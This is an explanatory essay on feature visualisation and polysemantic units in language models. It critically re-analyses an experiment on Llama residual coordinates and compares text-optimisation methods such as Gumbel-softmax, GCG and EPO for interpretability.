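# Mixed feature visualisations in larger language models: polysemantic neurons, superposition and comparison across model sizes

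## Neurons, features and feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is a way to study a trained neural network by picking one part of it, often a single neuron, and searching for the input that activates that part most strongly. If the search on an image classifier returns a picture full of curves, that is some evidence that the neuron detects curves. Researchers first used the method in computer vision and have since tried it on language models, where the search returns a string of text instead of a picture. The string may have an obvious theme or be a jumble. How to interpret a jumble depends on which part of the network the researcher picked, how the search ran, and how that part behaves on ordinary text.

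### One token through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token, such as "called" in "Nobody called the doctor", in a table that gives a list of numbers, the token's embedding. The numbers in the table start out random, and training adjusts them. In the large Llama model that *A Full Description of an LLM* describes, each embedding has 16,384 numbers, so a passage of 1,000 tokens enters the model as more than 16 million numbers.

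The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every later block reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers pass information to one another through it. Each block has two parts. The attention layer moves information between positions. At the position of "called" it can fetch something from "Nobody" and add it to the vector there. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list (typically four times as long), applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of that list, multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length, and adds the result to the stream. If x is the vector at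 one position, a block computes

x′ = x + attention(x)
x″ = x′ + W_out σ(W_in x′)

where σ is the nonlinear function, W_in and W_out are the two matrices, and the attention term also draws on the vectors at earlier positions. The next block starts from x″. GPT-3, for scale, has 96 such blocks. After the last one the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score as the possible next token.

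Each block only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. A later block can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this. They suspect that space in the stream is scarce. Halfway through a 50-block model, the earlier MLPs together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

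### Coordinates, neurons and directions

The words "neuron" and "feature" can refer to any of three objects. A residual coordinate is one entry of the residual stream, say the 2,000th number in the vector, and the model's width is the number of these entries. An MLP neuron is one entry of the longer list inside an MLP, after the nonlinear function. A direction is a pattern across many entries, represented by a unit vector d whose activation on x is the dot product d · x. A single coordinate is the special case where d has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else.

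Authors use "neuron" and "feature" in different ways. The web essay *Language Model Features*, which reports experiments on Meta's Llama models, applies both words to residual coordinates. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean an MLP neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines features as directions in the space of a layer's neurons. "Unit" is a convenient word for either a residual coordinate or an MLP neuron when the difference does not matter. "Feature" is better kept for a property of the input, such as being in Korean, that the network represents, usually as a direction.

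The difference between the two sorts of unit matters because the nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately. The simplest common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If two neurons hold the values 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the values become about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The results differ, so the choice of axes affects what the layer computes. Interpretability researchers say that such a layer has a privileged, or preferred, basis, which can encourage features to line up with individual neurons during training.

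Nothing equally obvious singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. Each MLP reads the stream through a matrix W_in and writes to it through a matrix W_out. Suppose the whole stream is rotated by a matrix R, so that x becomes Rx, and each W_in is replaced with W_in Rᵀ and each W_out with R W_out. Because RᵀR is the identity, W_in Rᵀ R x equals W_in x. If the other matrices that read from or write to the stream are changed in the same way, the neurons in every MLP receive the same inputs as before and the model gives the same output for every text, although each coordinate now holds something else. Elhage and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to study these coordinates as if they were neurons.

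Trained models do not fully fit this argument. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why, using a model with 200 million parameters and a width of 1,280. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 of these outlier coordinates. If features pointed in random directions, each would put only about 1/√1280 of its magnitude, or 3%, into any one coordinate, and the entries of a vector would follow a bell curve. The researchers tested this with kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. The model's vectors had far higher kurtosis, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

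One possible cause was layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read that treats coordinates separately to a small extent. The team replaced it with a version that does not, but the outliers remained. Their other experiments gave strong evidence against rounding error. They tentatively attribute the outliers to the remaining candidate, Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each parameter.

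Residual coordinates are therefore not wholly arbitrary in practice. But an unusually large value is not evidence that a coordinate represents one concept, and most coordinates in that model were not outliers. The default expectation for an ordinary coordinate is still that many features each contribute a little, so a jumbled visualisation would be unsurprising at any model size. A jumbled visualisation of an MLP neuron is harder to dismiss on these grounds, although the preferred basis does not guarantee that a neuron represents a single concept. Elhage and colleagues had little success interpreting MLP neurons, apart from some about 5% of the way through the model that often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

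### Searching for the most exciting input

Feature visualisation looks for

x* = argmax a(x)

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on input x, and x* is the input on which that activation is highest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, credit the core idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan and colleagues and show how it works on GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The search begins with an image of random noise. The network processes the image, and the researcher computes the gradient of the activation, which gives for every pixel the change in activation that a slight change in that pixel would cause. The search then shifts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. In symbols, each step replaces x with x + η∇a(x), where η sets the size of the step. Most of the images in the article took 2,560 steps.

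Left to itself, this procedure does not produce pictures of anything. It produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the neuron strongly and never occur in photographs. These resemble adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a network misbehave. So researchers add regularisers, which push the search towards more natural images:

- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. They suppress the noise, and some genuine edges with it.
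- Random transformations shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns which survive the disturbance can build up. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.
- Learned priors confine the search to images that a second, generative network considers plausible. The results look the most realistic, but it becomes unclear how much of the picture comes from the unit and how much from the prior.

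In the simplest case, the search now maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures how unnatural the input is and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The resulting picture depends on both the unit and the regulariser, so two researchers who study the same neuron with different settings can get different pictures.

A successful search can also mislead, because it normally returns one extreme example. One GoogLeNet neuron responds to many kinds of ball, but this variety appeared only when Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images together and rewarded differences between them.

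Feature visualisation is harder for text than for images. *Sentence Representation with Language Models* explains that a pixel can take any value between dark and bright, while a word is either at a given place in a sentence or not. There is no token a hundredth of the way from "called" to "doctor", so the search cannot move in small steps. Trying every possible input works only for very short ones, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings.

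One way round the problem is to run gradient ascent on the embeddings, which are continuous, and then find the nearest tokens. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on a small recurrent network, an older kind of language model, which they had trained on image captions. The vectors they found had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). When they substituted the nearest words, the neurons responded less strongly than they did to phrases from the captions. Later methods, including Thompson and colleagues', search over tokens directly.

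### Looking through real text instead

The main alternative to optimisation is to run a large body of real text through the model and keep the passages that activate the unit most, called its dataset examples. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes dataset examples, used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3 million tokens, for one set of directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The passages are natural and varied, and a researcher can look at those that activate the unit moderately as well as those that activate it most.

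The dataset examples that most activate a neuron can be ambiguous because some things often appear together. If the top images for a vision neuron all show a dog with a ball, as in an example from the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the neuron may be responding to the dog, the ball or both. Real text can also lack combinations that would reveal more about a neuron. Poerner and colleagues examined a neuron that helps to predict the word "race". The phrase in the captions that activated it most was "finish line at a horse", which suggests horse racing. Their best search method returned a string of words about horses and motorcycles that activated the neuron more, so the captions had shown only one of its two subjects.

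Thompson and colleagues studied a contrasting example in a larger model, an MLP neuron in the tenth layer of the open 12-billion-parameter language model Pythia 12B. Their search found prompts full of "for example", "i.e." and even the misspelling "exmaple", which someone reading through a dataset would be unlikely to meet. Almost all the prompts that activated the neuron above 5 had to do with examples, but many other prompts produced activations up to about 5. The optimised inputs with the highest activations alone would have made the neuron seem more specific to examples than it is.

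Olah and colleagues treat optimised images and dataset examples as complementary. Everything in an optimised image is there because it raised the neuron's activation, which establishes a causal link. Dataset examples test how the neuron behaves in use and whether a second kind of input also activates it.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Units often respond to several unrelated features, and such units are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples. One is a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 (also called GoogLeNet) that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other is a neuron in a small language model with a single block and 512 MLP neurons. It responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web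 server) and Korean text.

Olah and colleagues argue that the vision neuron responds to cats and cars separately, not to a hidden common factor such as a feline curve in a car's bonnet, because its visualisations contain recognisable cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Such neurons are not rare. According to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

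Polysemanticity is a property of a unit, and a jumbled string is the result of one search. Either can occur without the other. The search can return a coherent input for a polysemantic unit if one feature excites the unit much more than the rest do. It can also return a jumbled string for a unit with a single meaning if it stops at a poor solution.

In *Language Model Features*, a search on residual coordinate 2,000 returned "called called called called called" in the first block of the 7-, 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models. At block 32 of the largest model, the same search on coordinate 2,000 returned "called planlearason current". Polysemanticity that increases with model size would explain the change, but so would a search that works less well through 32 blocks than through one. The comparison may also be invalid, because a coordinate deep in one model may have no counterpart in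 another model or at another depth, even if the numbers match.

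## The Llama experiment and what its outputs show

In the Llama experiment, reported in the undated web essay *Language Model Features*, Benjamin Badger investigated which inputs each coordinate of a language model responds to. The experiment used three models from Meta's first Llama family (7B, 13B and 30B). For each chosen coordinate, Badger searched for the five-token input that would raise its value the most. Most searches returned one word repeated five times. The jumbled strings that suggest polysemanticity in larger models make up three lines of output, all from block 32 of the 30B model.

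### How the search worked

Each run works on five vectors, one for each token position. Badger passes them through the model as far as the chosen block, reads the chosen coordinate at every position, and measures how far the five values fall short of a large constant C:

L(e) = |C − O₁(e)| + |C − O₂(e)| + … + |C − O₅(e)|

Here e stands for the five vectors and Oₙ(e) for the value of the coordinate at position n. The search then takes many small steps that lower L:

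e ← e − η∇L(e)

While all five values are below C, L(e) equals 5C minus their sum. Lowering L is therefore the same as raising the sum, and the size of C doesn't affect the direction of a step. This is ordinary feature visualisation by gradient ascent with no regulariser, so nothing keeps the vectors near the embeddings of real tokens.

The result still has to become text. Llama's embedding table E has one row for each of its 32,000 tokens and, in the 7B model, 4,096 columns; *Inside LLaMA 2* (2023) gives the same dimensions for a model of the next generation. Badger multiplies each optimised vector by the table's Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a matrix has when it is not square. For a table of this shape, that gives

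s = e (EᵀE)⁻¹ Eᵀ

where e is now the vector at one position and s is a list of 32,000 scores. The token with the highest score goes into the string. If e is the embedding of a real token, the highest score usually belongs to that token. If e is far from every real embedding, some token still comes out on top, and putting that token into the model may do little to the coordinate.

Poerner and colleagues found this weakness in their optimised vectors, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word. Badger replies, correctly, that cosine similarity depends heavily on the number of dimensions. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so 0.24 would be a strong resemblance between vectors that long. Badger adds that a vector that decoded as "calling" in Llama 7B was much closer to the embedding of "calling" than the embedding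 of "called" was.

The other reply is that gradient descent on embeddings has elsewhere recovered a target text exactly. That task is easier in one important way, because the search has to match thousands of coordinates at once, which leaves few possible answers. A search that only has to raise one coordinate leaves the others unconstrained. Recovery also sometimes fails. In *Language Modeling and Discrete Encodings*, also by Badger, one search for a target text could choose only from the words of a separate twelve-word sentence about the colour of the sky. After 20,000 steps on a trained model, it returned "day or day blue or". On the same model before training, the search recovered the target text after 200 steps, but with all 12 blocks of GPT-2 it failed on both the trained and untrained versions.

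Badger gives no values for C, η or the number of steps in the Llama runs, and no activations for the strings they returned. The missing activations matter most, because without them readers can't tell whether "called planlearason current" activates coordinate 2000 of the 30B model more strongly than "called" repeated five times. If it does not, the search missed a better input, and the string is poor evidence about the coordinate.

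### The three mixed strings, token by token

These are the results for the three coordinates that Badger tested at block 32 of the 30B model:

| Coordinate | 7B, 13B and 30B, block 1 | 30B, block 4 | 30B, block 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | called called called called called | called called called called called | called planlearason current |
| 2001 | ItemItemItemItemItem | ItemItemItemItemItem | `******** doesn())ason current` |
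| 2002 | urauraurauraura | urauraurauraura | ura statlearason current |

Many Llama tokens are fragments of words, which is why some run together. Each string has five tokens, and the three strings in the last column line up if they are divided like this:

| Coordinate | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | called | plan | lear | ason | current |
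| 2001 | `********` | doesn | `())` | ason | current |
| 2002 | ura | stat | lear | ason | current |

The strings for coordinates 2000 and 2002 still begin with the expected word, the one returned at block 1. All three strings end in "ason" and "current", and two have "lear" in the middle, so 8 of the 15 tokens also appear in the same position for another coordinate. Only the remaining five, "plan", "stat", "doesn", the asterisks and the brackets, are both new and particular to one coordinate. If each string listed the unrelated features that activate its coordinate, three coordinates would be unlikely to share the same features in the same positions.

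Some of Badger's other runs suggest where the shared tokens come from. In block 1 of the 7B model, Badger raised coordinate 2000 at one position at a time and left the other four out of the objective. The results were:

- called, I, ger, Also, lass
- are, called, ger, Also, lass
- are, I, called, Also, lass
- are, I, ger, called, lass
- are, I, ger, Also, called

"Called" appears at whichever position Badger targeted, and each of the other positions has the same word in every run. The most likely explanation is that all five runs started from the same vectors, which decode as "are I ger Also lass", and that the search barely changed the vectors it did not target. One position can affect another only through attention, and that effect can be weak. In *Information between tokens*, Badger says a pure distance objective is insufficient for carrying information between tokens and tries one based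 on angles instead.

By the same reasoning, the starting vectors of the 30B runs may decode as "ason current". The search at block 32 was supposed to raise the coordinate at all five positions, so leftover starting tokens would mean that it had not finished, or had got stuck, at the later ones. Alternatively, "ason" and "current" may raise many coordinates at that depth. Badger does not show the starting vectors, so it is not possible to tell from the outputs which explanation is right. Neither requires coordinate 2000 to respond to several unrelated features.

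An untrained model produces similar strings. At block 4 of a 7B model with random weights, Badger's search on four coordinates returned these tokens:

- are, called, data, called, met
- Item, lar, Item, Item, met
- ura, Field, ura, ura, ura
- vec, vec, vec, really, pha

These strings are less mixed than the ones from the 30B model, since 12 of the 20 tokens are the expected word, compared with 2 of 15. But they are still mixed, and two of them end in the same token. The network that produced them had not been trained on any text, so it had no learned features to store in superposition. The search can therefore produce mixed strings with a shared ending in a small, four-block model for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned.

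### Size and depth change together

A comparison between model sizes should keep everything else the same, above all the depth of the block. The three models have 32, 40 and 60 blocks. These are all the runs in which Badger raised coordinates from 2000 upwards, one at a time and at every position, through all the earlier blocks of a trained model:

| Model | Block | Relative depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
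| 7B | 1, 4 and 8 of 32 | 0.03 to 0.25 | one repeated word |
| 13B | 1 of 40 | 0.03 | one repeated word |
| 30B | 1 and 4 of 60 | 0.02 to 0.07 | one repeated word |
| 30B | 32 of 60 | 0.53 | mixed |

The only change from clean to mixed is between block 4 and block 32 of the 30B model, at a relative depth of 0.53. Model size and training are the same at both blocks, so if the change has a single cause, these runs point to depth. The experiment has no outputs from the 7B or 13B model beyond a relative depth of 0.25, so it does not show whether they would have stayed clean halfway up. Training data also complicates the comparison between models, because Meta trained the 30B model on more text than the other two, as Badger notes.

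Badger obtained clean strings at block 32 of the 13B model, at a relative depth of 0.8, but the search went through that block alone, without the 31 before it, so the result does not supply the missing comparison. Badger reports that most single blocks of the 7B and 30B models also give clean strings. A block adds its output to the vector it receives, so the search can raise coordinate 2000 of the output by raising coordinate 2000 of the input, whether or not the earlier blocks could produce that input from text. The clean strings therefore do not show what the coordinate responds to when the whole model runs, but they suggest that the trouble in the 30B model begins when the search has to go through many blocks.

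Badger offers a second comparison as evidence that the 30B model is different. In these runs the search raised every coordinate at one position, instead of one coordinate at every position. At block 4, the 13B model returned strings such as "column tamb mar marity", and the 30B model returned strings such as "oss yearsering yearsoss". The 30B strings are no more mixed than the 13B strings, and they repeat more, reusing "oss", "ering" and "years". The 13B strings were already mixed at block 1, and they changed again at blocks 4, 8 and 12. The two searches also maximised different quantities, because the objective adds up all the coordinates and the 30B model has more of them.

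Badger also tried a greedy search, which builds a string from left to right without gradients or decoding. It tries every token in the vocabulary in the first position, keeps the one that gives the coordinate its highest value, then does the same for the second position, and so on. Each position of a Llama string takes 32,000 trials. The search can miss the best four-token string, because that string may not start with the best first token, but it considers only real tokens.

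Badger ran greedy search on coordinates 0 to 3 of the 7B model. The strings were somewhat mixed even at block 1, where coordinate 0 gave "Hein Hein mang Hein" and coordinate 1 gave "cyl szere Woj cyl". Badger writes that each coordinate keeps the same first token for the first dozen blocks, but the printed results show this only for coordinate 1, which starts with "cyl" at blocks 1, 4, 8 and 12. Coordinates 0 and 3 keep their first token only from block 4 to block 12, and coordinate 2 switches back and forth. This partial agreement ends from block 16 onwards. Coordinate 1 gives "dataframe Broad Mediabestanden" at block 16 and "aussianclar circuit" at block 24, although one string at block 24 repeats "CUR" three times.

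Block 16 of 32 is at a relative depth of 0.5, close to the 0.53 of block 32 in the 30B model. So the smallest of the three models also gives mixed strings about halfway up when the search can cover every token. This is good evidence that mixed strings do not require a large model. It does not rule out an increase with size, because Badger did not run greedy search on the 13B or 30B model and coordinates 0 to 3 are not the ones in the table.

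### A test with a known answer

For one-token inputs, a complete search is possible, and its answer is correct by definition. Badger ran every token in GPT-2's vocabulary through the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, in about two seconds. The table compares the winners for coordinates 0 to 3 with what gradient descent returned for the same coordinates:

| Method | Coordinate 0 | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
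|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete search, block 1 | Pwr | Claud | Peb | View |
| Complete search, blocks 2, 4 and 8 | ItemTracker | watched | Peb | (@ |
| Gradient descent on distance | for | im | G | $ |
| Gradient descent on angle | ! | " | qu | $ |

Neither gradient method found a correct token. Badger then tried a third version, which pushes the input towards a single token at every step. At block 1 it returned "cris", "Cola", "Cass" and "Holt", all of them wrong. Oddly, two of its answers, "Cass" at block 1 and "assetsadobe" at block 8, are correct for the same coordinates of GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), but Badger does not comment on this.

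Complete search and gradient descent also gave different results on the effects of model size and training. In Llama, gradient descent returned the same words for the same coordinates at all three sizes, and again at block 1 of an untrained 7B model. Badger found both results surprising, since vision transformers of different sizes show little similarity between units with the same number. In GPT-2, complete search found different tokens for the small and medium models at all four coordinates. Within each trained GPT-2 model, most of the tokens it found stayed the same from block to block, but in an untrained one they changed at every block Badger tested.

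Greedy search on four-token strings gave similar results. Trained GPT-2 returned "Peb Peb Peb Peb" for coordinate 2 at blocks 1, 4 and 8, while an untrained copy returned strings like "Officers ii Denis variability". Training and size both mattered in the exact tests, but neither did in the Llama gradient tests at block 1. A result that stays the same regardless of model size or weights may come from the procedure rather than the models. The disagreement does not prove that the Llama results are wrong, because GPT-2 and Llama are different models.

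### Are the clean words only numbers?

In Llama 7B, the search on coordinates 0, 1 and 2 returned the special markers for an unknown token, the start of a sequence and the end of a sequence, respectively. *OBSOLETE*, a superseded chapter of a programming tutorial, goes through the vocabulary file of the tokenizer that Llama 1 and Llama 2 share. In that file, the unknown-token marker is token 0 and the start marker is token 1, and the file's settings give the end marker the number 2. Each coordinate therefore returned the token with the same number.

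If the pattern continues, the strings the search returned for coordinates 2000 to 2004 ("called", "Item", "ura", "vec" and "eme") are tokens 2000 to 2004. This is unconfirmed, because the chapter lists token 1,000 ("ied") and token 10,000 ("ång") but not the ones in between. Anyone with the tokenizer file can quickly check the five numbers.

The first half of an explanation follows from the way a transformer adds to the residual stream. After any number of blocks, the value of coordinate f at one position is

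O = e_f + (everything the blocks have added to coordinate f)

where e_f is entry f of the starting embedding. Raising e_f by some amount raises the first term by exactly that amount, whatever the weights are. Every step of the search therefore pushes up entry f of the embedding, in a trained or an untrained model of any size. The blocks also pull on other entries, but with only one block or a few in the way, the direct push can easily dominate. The search on coordinate 2000 then ends with a vector whose largest entry is number 2000.

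The decoding that Badger describes should turn such a vector into, roughly, the token whose own embedding has an especially large entry in column 2000, not into token 2000. With a random table, that token could be any of the 32,000, and a different table would give a different one. Three separately trained models and an untrained one would be very unlikely to agree on all five words by chance. A small coding error would explain the agreement. If the program took the position of the largest of the vector's own 4,096 entries as the token number, instead of the position of the largest of the 32,000 scores, coordinate 2000 would always come out as token 2000.

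This is an inference, but several other outputs fit it:

- When Badger raised coordinates 0 to 3 together, the string contained only tokens 0, 1 and 2. When Badger raised 2000 to 2003 together, the result was "vec calledura calledvec", made up only of words that those coordinates had returned separately. Badger calls these outputs somewhat unpredictable. They are what the slip would produce if one of the four raised entries were the largest at each position.
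- GPT-2's vocabulary begins with punctuation marks in their standard computer order, so tokens 0 to 3 are !, ", # and $. Gradient descent on angle returned !, ", "qu" and $ for coordinates 0 to 3, which is three matches out of four. Gradient descent on distance returned one match, the $.
- When Badger raised coordinate 2000 at single positions of the untrained 7B model, "are", "I", "ger", "Also" and "lass" turned up again in the other positions, with some replacements such as "data" and "ample". A random starting vector should decode as different words through a different table. The slip would ignore the table. The words could also recur if every run started from the embeddings of those five real tokens.
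- Low token numbers in Llama mostly belong to common fragments, and the slip could return only low numbers. The gradient strings consist largely of everyday words and fragments such as "part", "year" and "would". Greedy search, which can choose from the whole vocabulary, returned "postgresql", "webpack" and "Mediabestanden".

There is also evidence against the slip. Badger states that the decoding used the pseudoinverse, and *Sentence Representation with Language Models* and related pages by Badger use that method to turn embeddings back into text. The vector that decoded as "calling" was also close to the real embedding of "calling", which would be unexpected if the slip had occurred. Badger's essay includes the code for greedy search but not for the gradient runs on Llama, so readers cannot check which calculation produced the strings.

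If the inference is correct, "called called called called called" shows only that entry 2000 was the largest in the vector at every position, not that coordinate 2000 responds most strongly to the word "called". The apparent agreement between model sizes would then not be a finding about Llama. Badger uses that agreement to suggest why people can combine layers from different models, and gives the example of Goliath 120B, which merges two variants of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Both variants are the same size, so Goliath's success would not support agreement between sizes anyway.

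The mixed strings would also mean something different. "Called planlearason current" would show that entry 2000 was still the largest at the first position, and that four other entries were larger at the remaining positions. The search may have failed to raise entry 2000 above the random starting values. Or, through 32 blocks, other entries of the embedding may have affected coordinate 2000 more than entry 2000 did. This second explanation could hold whether the coordinate has many features or one, because the blocks can compute even a single feature from many entries of the embedding.

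## How inputs are optimised for language models, and how the search fails

Badger's gradient search uses the simplest kind of method for text, which optimises continuous vectors and converts them to tokens at the end. Other methods steer the search towards real tokens as it runs, or search only among real tokens. None is guaranteed to find the best input. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that the problem is generally non-convex for vision networks, so gradient ascent looks for a local maximum. No small change improves such an input, but a much better one may exist.

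### Ascent on embeddings

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on a large scale in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. They used a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with 12 blocks and a width of 768. The search adjusted the weights in a weighted sum of the embeddings of all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, and this sum was the input. The weights could be negative or large, so the resulting vector could lie anywhere in the embedding space. The team ran 5,000 steps for each of 924 units, 77 per block, and then looked for the word whose embedding was closest to each optimised vector.

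The vectors raised their units' activations to 42.5 on average. The best single word for each unit, found by trying the whole vocabulary, reached only 1.28, about 3% as much. The vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the embeddings of those words, so length does not explain the gap.

The closest words were not very informative. Their average cosine similarity to the optimised vectors was 0.124, while "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". A random vector would do about as well, since the closest of 30,522 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a similarity of about 0.15. For one unit in the first block, the three closest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". For 99.7% of units, the closest word was not the word that activated the unit most. This kind of search can therefore return unrelated words for units in the first block of a fairly small model.

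Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, but they acknowledge that the search may instead have found adversarial inputs in a part of the input space that contains no words. Their "neurons" are entries of the 768-number output of a block's last matrix, which makes them closer to residual coordinates than to MLP neurons, and there was little reason to expect each coordinate to encode one word.

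The same search worked much better on groups of units. For each of 100 target words, Baeumel and colleagues picked the units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's own maximum, and optimised an input vector to raise their average activation. With 10 units, the target was never the closest word to the resulting vector. With 250 units it was the closest in 67% of cases, and with 450 in 65%. For example, the vector optimised for "hilltop" was closest to "hilltop", followed by "rooftop" and "horizon". They suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons.

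This is good evidence that gradient ascent can recover a word when the target is specific enough, but weaker evidence about how BERT stores words, because the target word determined which units went into the group.

### Blending tokens, then choosing one

Poerner and colleagues tried to keep the search close to real words while it ran. They too fed the network a weighted sum of embeddings, but they used a softmax to make the weights positive and add up to 1. On its own this is not enough, because the search can settle on a smooth blend of many tokens, which the network never received in training. So they used a version called Gumbel-softmax:

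p = softmax((log q + g) / τ)

Here q is the list of softmax weights, g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature. At a high temperature, p blends many tokens. As the temperature falls, nearly all the weight moves to one token. At the end, the search keeps the highest-weighted token at each position.

On a small caption model, Gumbel-softmax found inputs with higher activations than the best phrases in the captions. Free weights, a plain softmax and ascent on embeddings all did worse than the captions. For one unit that responds to food, the best caption phrase was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48. Gumbel-softmax reached 64 with "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", in which every word except "fangs" relates to food.

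The method was much less reliable when Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) adapted it to BERT in *What does BERT dream of?*. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, so the search only had to improve on a good input. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but others did not get back to their starting activation. Replacing a single word worked more often than rewriting the whole sentence, but it still sometimes failed.

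Bäuerle and Wexler found two likely reasons why the search fails. The first is that it can rule out the best token too early. In one run, the search had to replace a single word, and a check of the whole vocabulary showed that "hands" was the best choice. But "hands" had a very low weight in the blend, and as the temperature fell the search could no longer return to it. Only the fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles" remained, and none activated the neuron strongly. The second reason is that tokens with similar embeddings need not produce similar activations. One neuron responded strongly to "for" and much less to the tokens closest to it. A gradient describes the effect of a small movement, so it provides little information about an isolated peak like this.

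### Swapping real tokens

A third approach keeps a string of real tokens at every step and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. If e is the embedding of the current token at some position and e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, the estimated effect of the swap on the activation f is

f(new) − f(old) ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇f

where ∇f is the gradient at that position. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) draws candidates from the tokens with the best estimates, runs each candidate string through the model to get its true activation, and keeps the best.

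Thompson and colleagues extended GCG into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which also rewards fluent text. For a string t of n tokens, it maximises

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ H(m(t₁ … tᵢ), tᵢ₊₁)

where m(t₁ … tᵢ) is a language model's prediction after the first i tokens. H is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that comes next. Its average over the string is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. Passages of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues therefore treat strings below about 6 as plausible text.

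The right value of λ varies from unit to unit, so EPO uses eight values at once, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. It works like this:

1. Start with eight random strings of 12 tokens.
2. For each string, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each string, and in each copy replace the token at one random position with a random token from that position's shortlist.
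4. Score all 256 copies under each of the eight values of λ, and keep the best copy for each value. The same copy can win more than once.
5. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all.

EPO and GCG frequently get stuck, so EPO restarts every 30 rounds. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeps the string that scores best for that value, and discards the others. The results are worse at first, but within ten rounds they are typically better than before at every level of fluency. A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor and returns a range of strings, from fluent ones with modest activations to gibberish with high activations.

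Restarts do not solve the problem, partly because EPO changes one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search can reject that step even when replacing both tokens would be an improvement.

### What one mixed string can mean

In Pythia 12B, a single neuron can look very different from one optimised string to the next. For neuron 0 in layer 2, the results include "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", with an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of 4.4, and "OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense CopyrightSent", with an activation of 6.71 and a cross-entropy of 12. A search without a fluency penalty would favour strings like the second, regardless of what the neuron does on normal text.

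The result also depends on where the search starts. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10, the "example" neuron, with a different random start each time. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among strings with a cross-entropy below 5. The neuron's theme is reliable only above an activation of about 5, so a researcher who had only the weakest run could have got a string unrelated to examples. Even one of the strongest strings, "following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example,", is mostly gibberish, and the theme becomes clear only when "example" recurs in other runs.

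The strings for neuron 1000 in layer 3, by contrast, remain mixed at the highest activations, which exceed the 4.6 of its best dataset example. They contain words for components (such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem"), list markers (such as "1:" and "2:") and the word "depending". Repeated searches that reach high activations and still find unrelated triggers are much better evidence of polysemanticity than one jumbled string. The neuron is in an early layer, so this kind of mixture does not require great depth.

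Thompson and colleagues also measured how much each token contributes by trying 32 replacements at each position and recording how far the activation fell. The activation of neuron 1000 depends very heavily on the last few tokens, so the earlier words in its strings may be mostly left over from the search.

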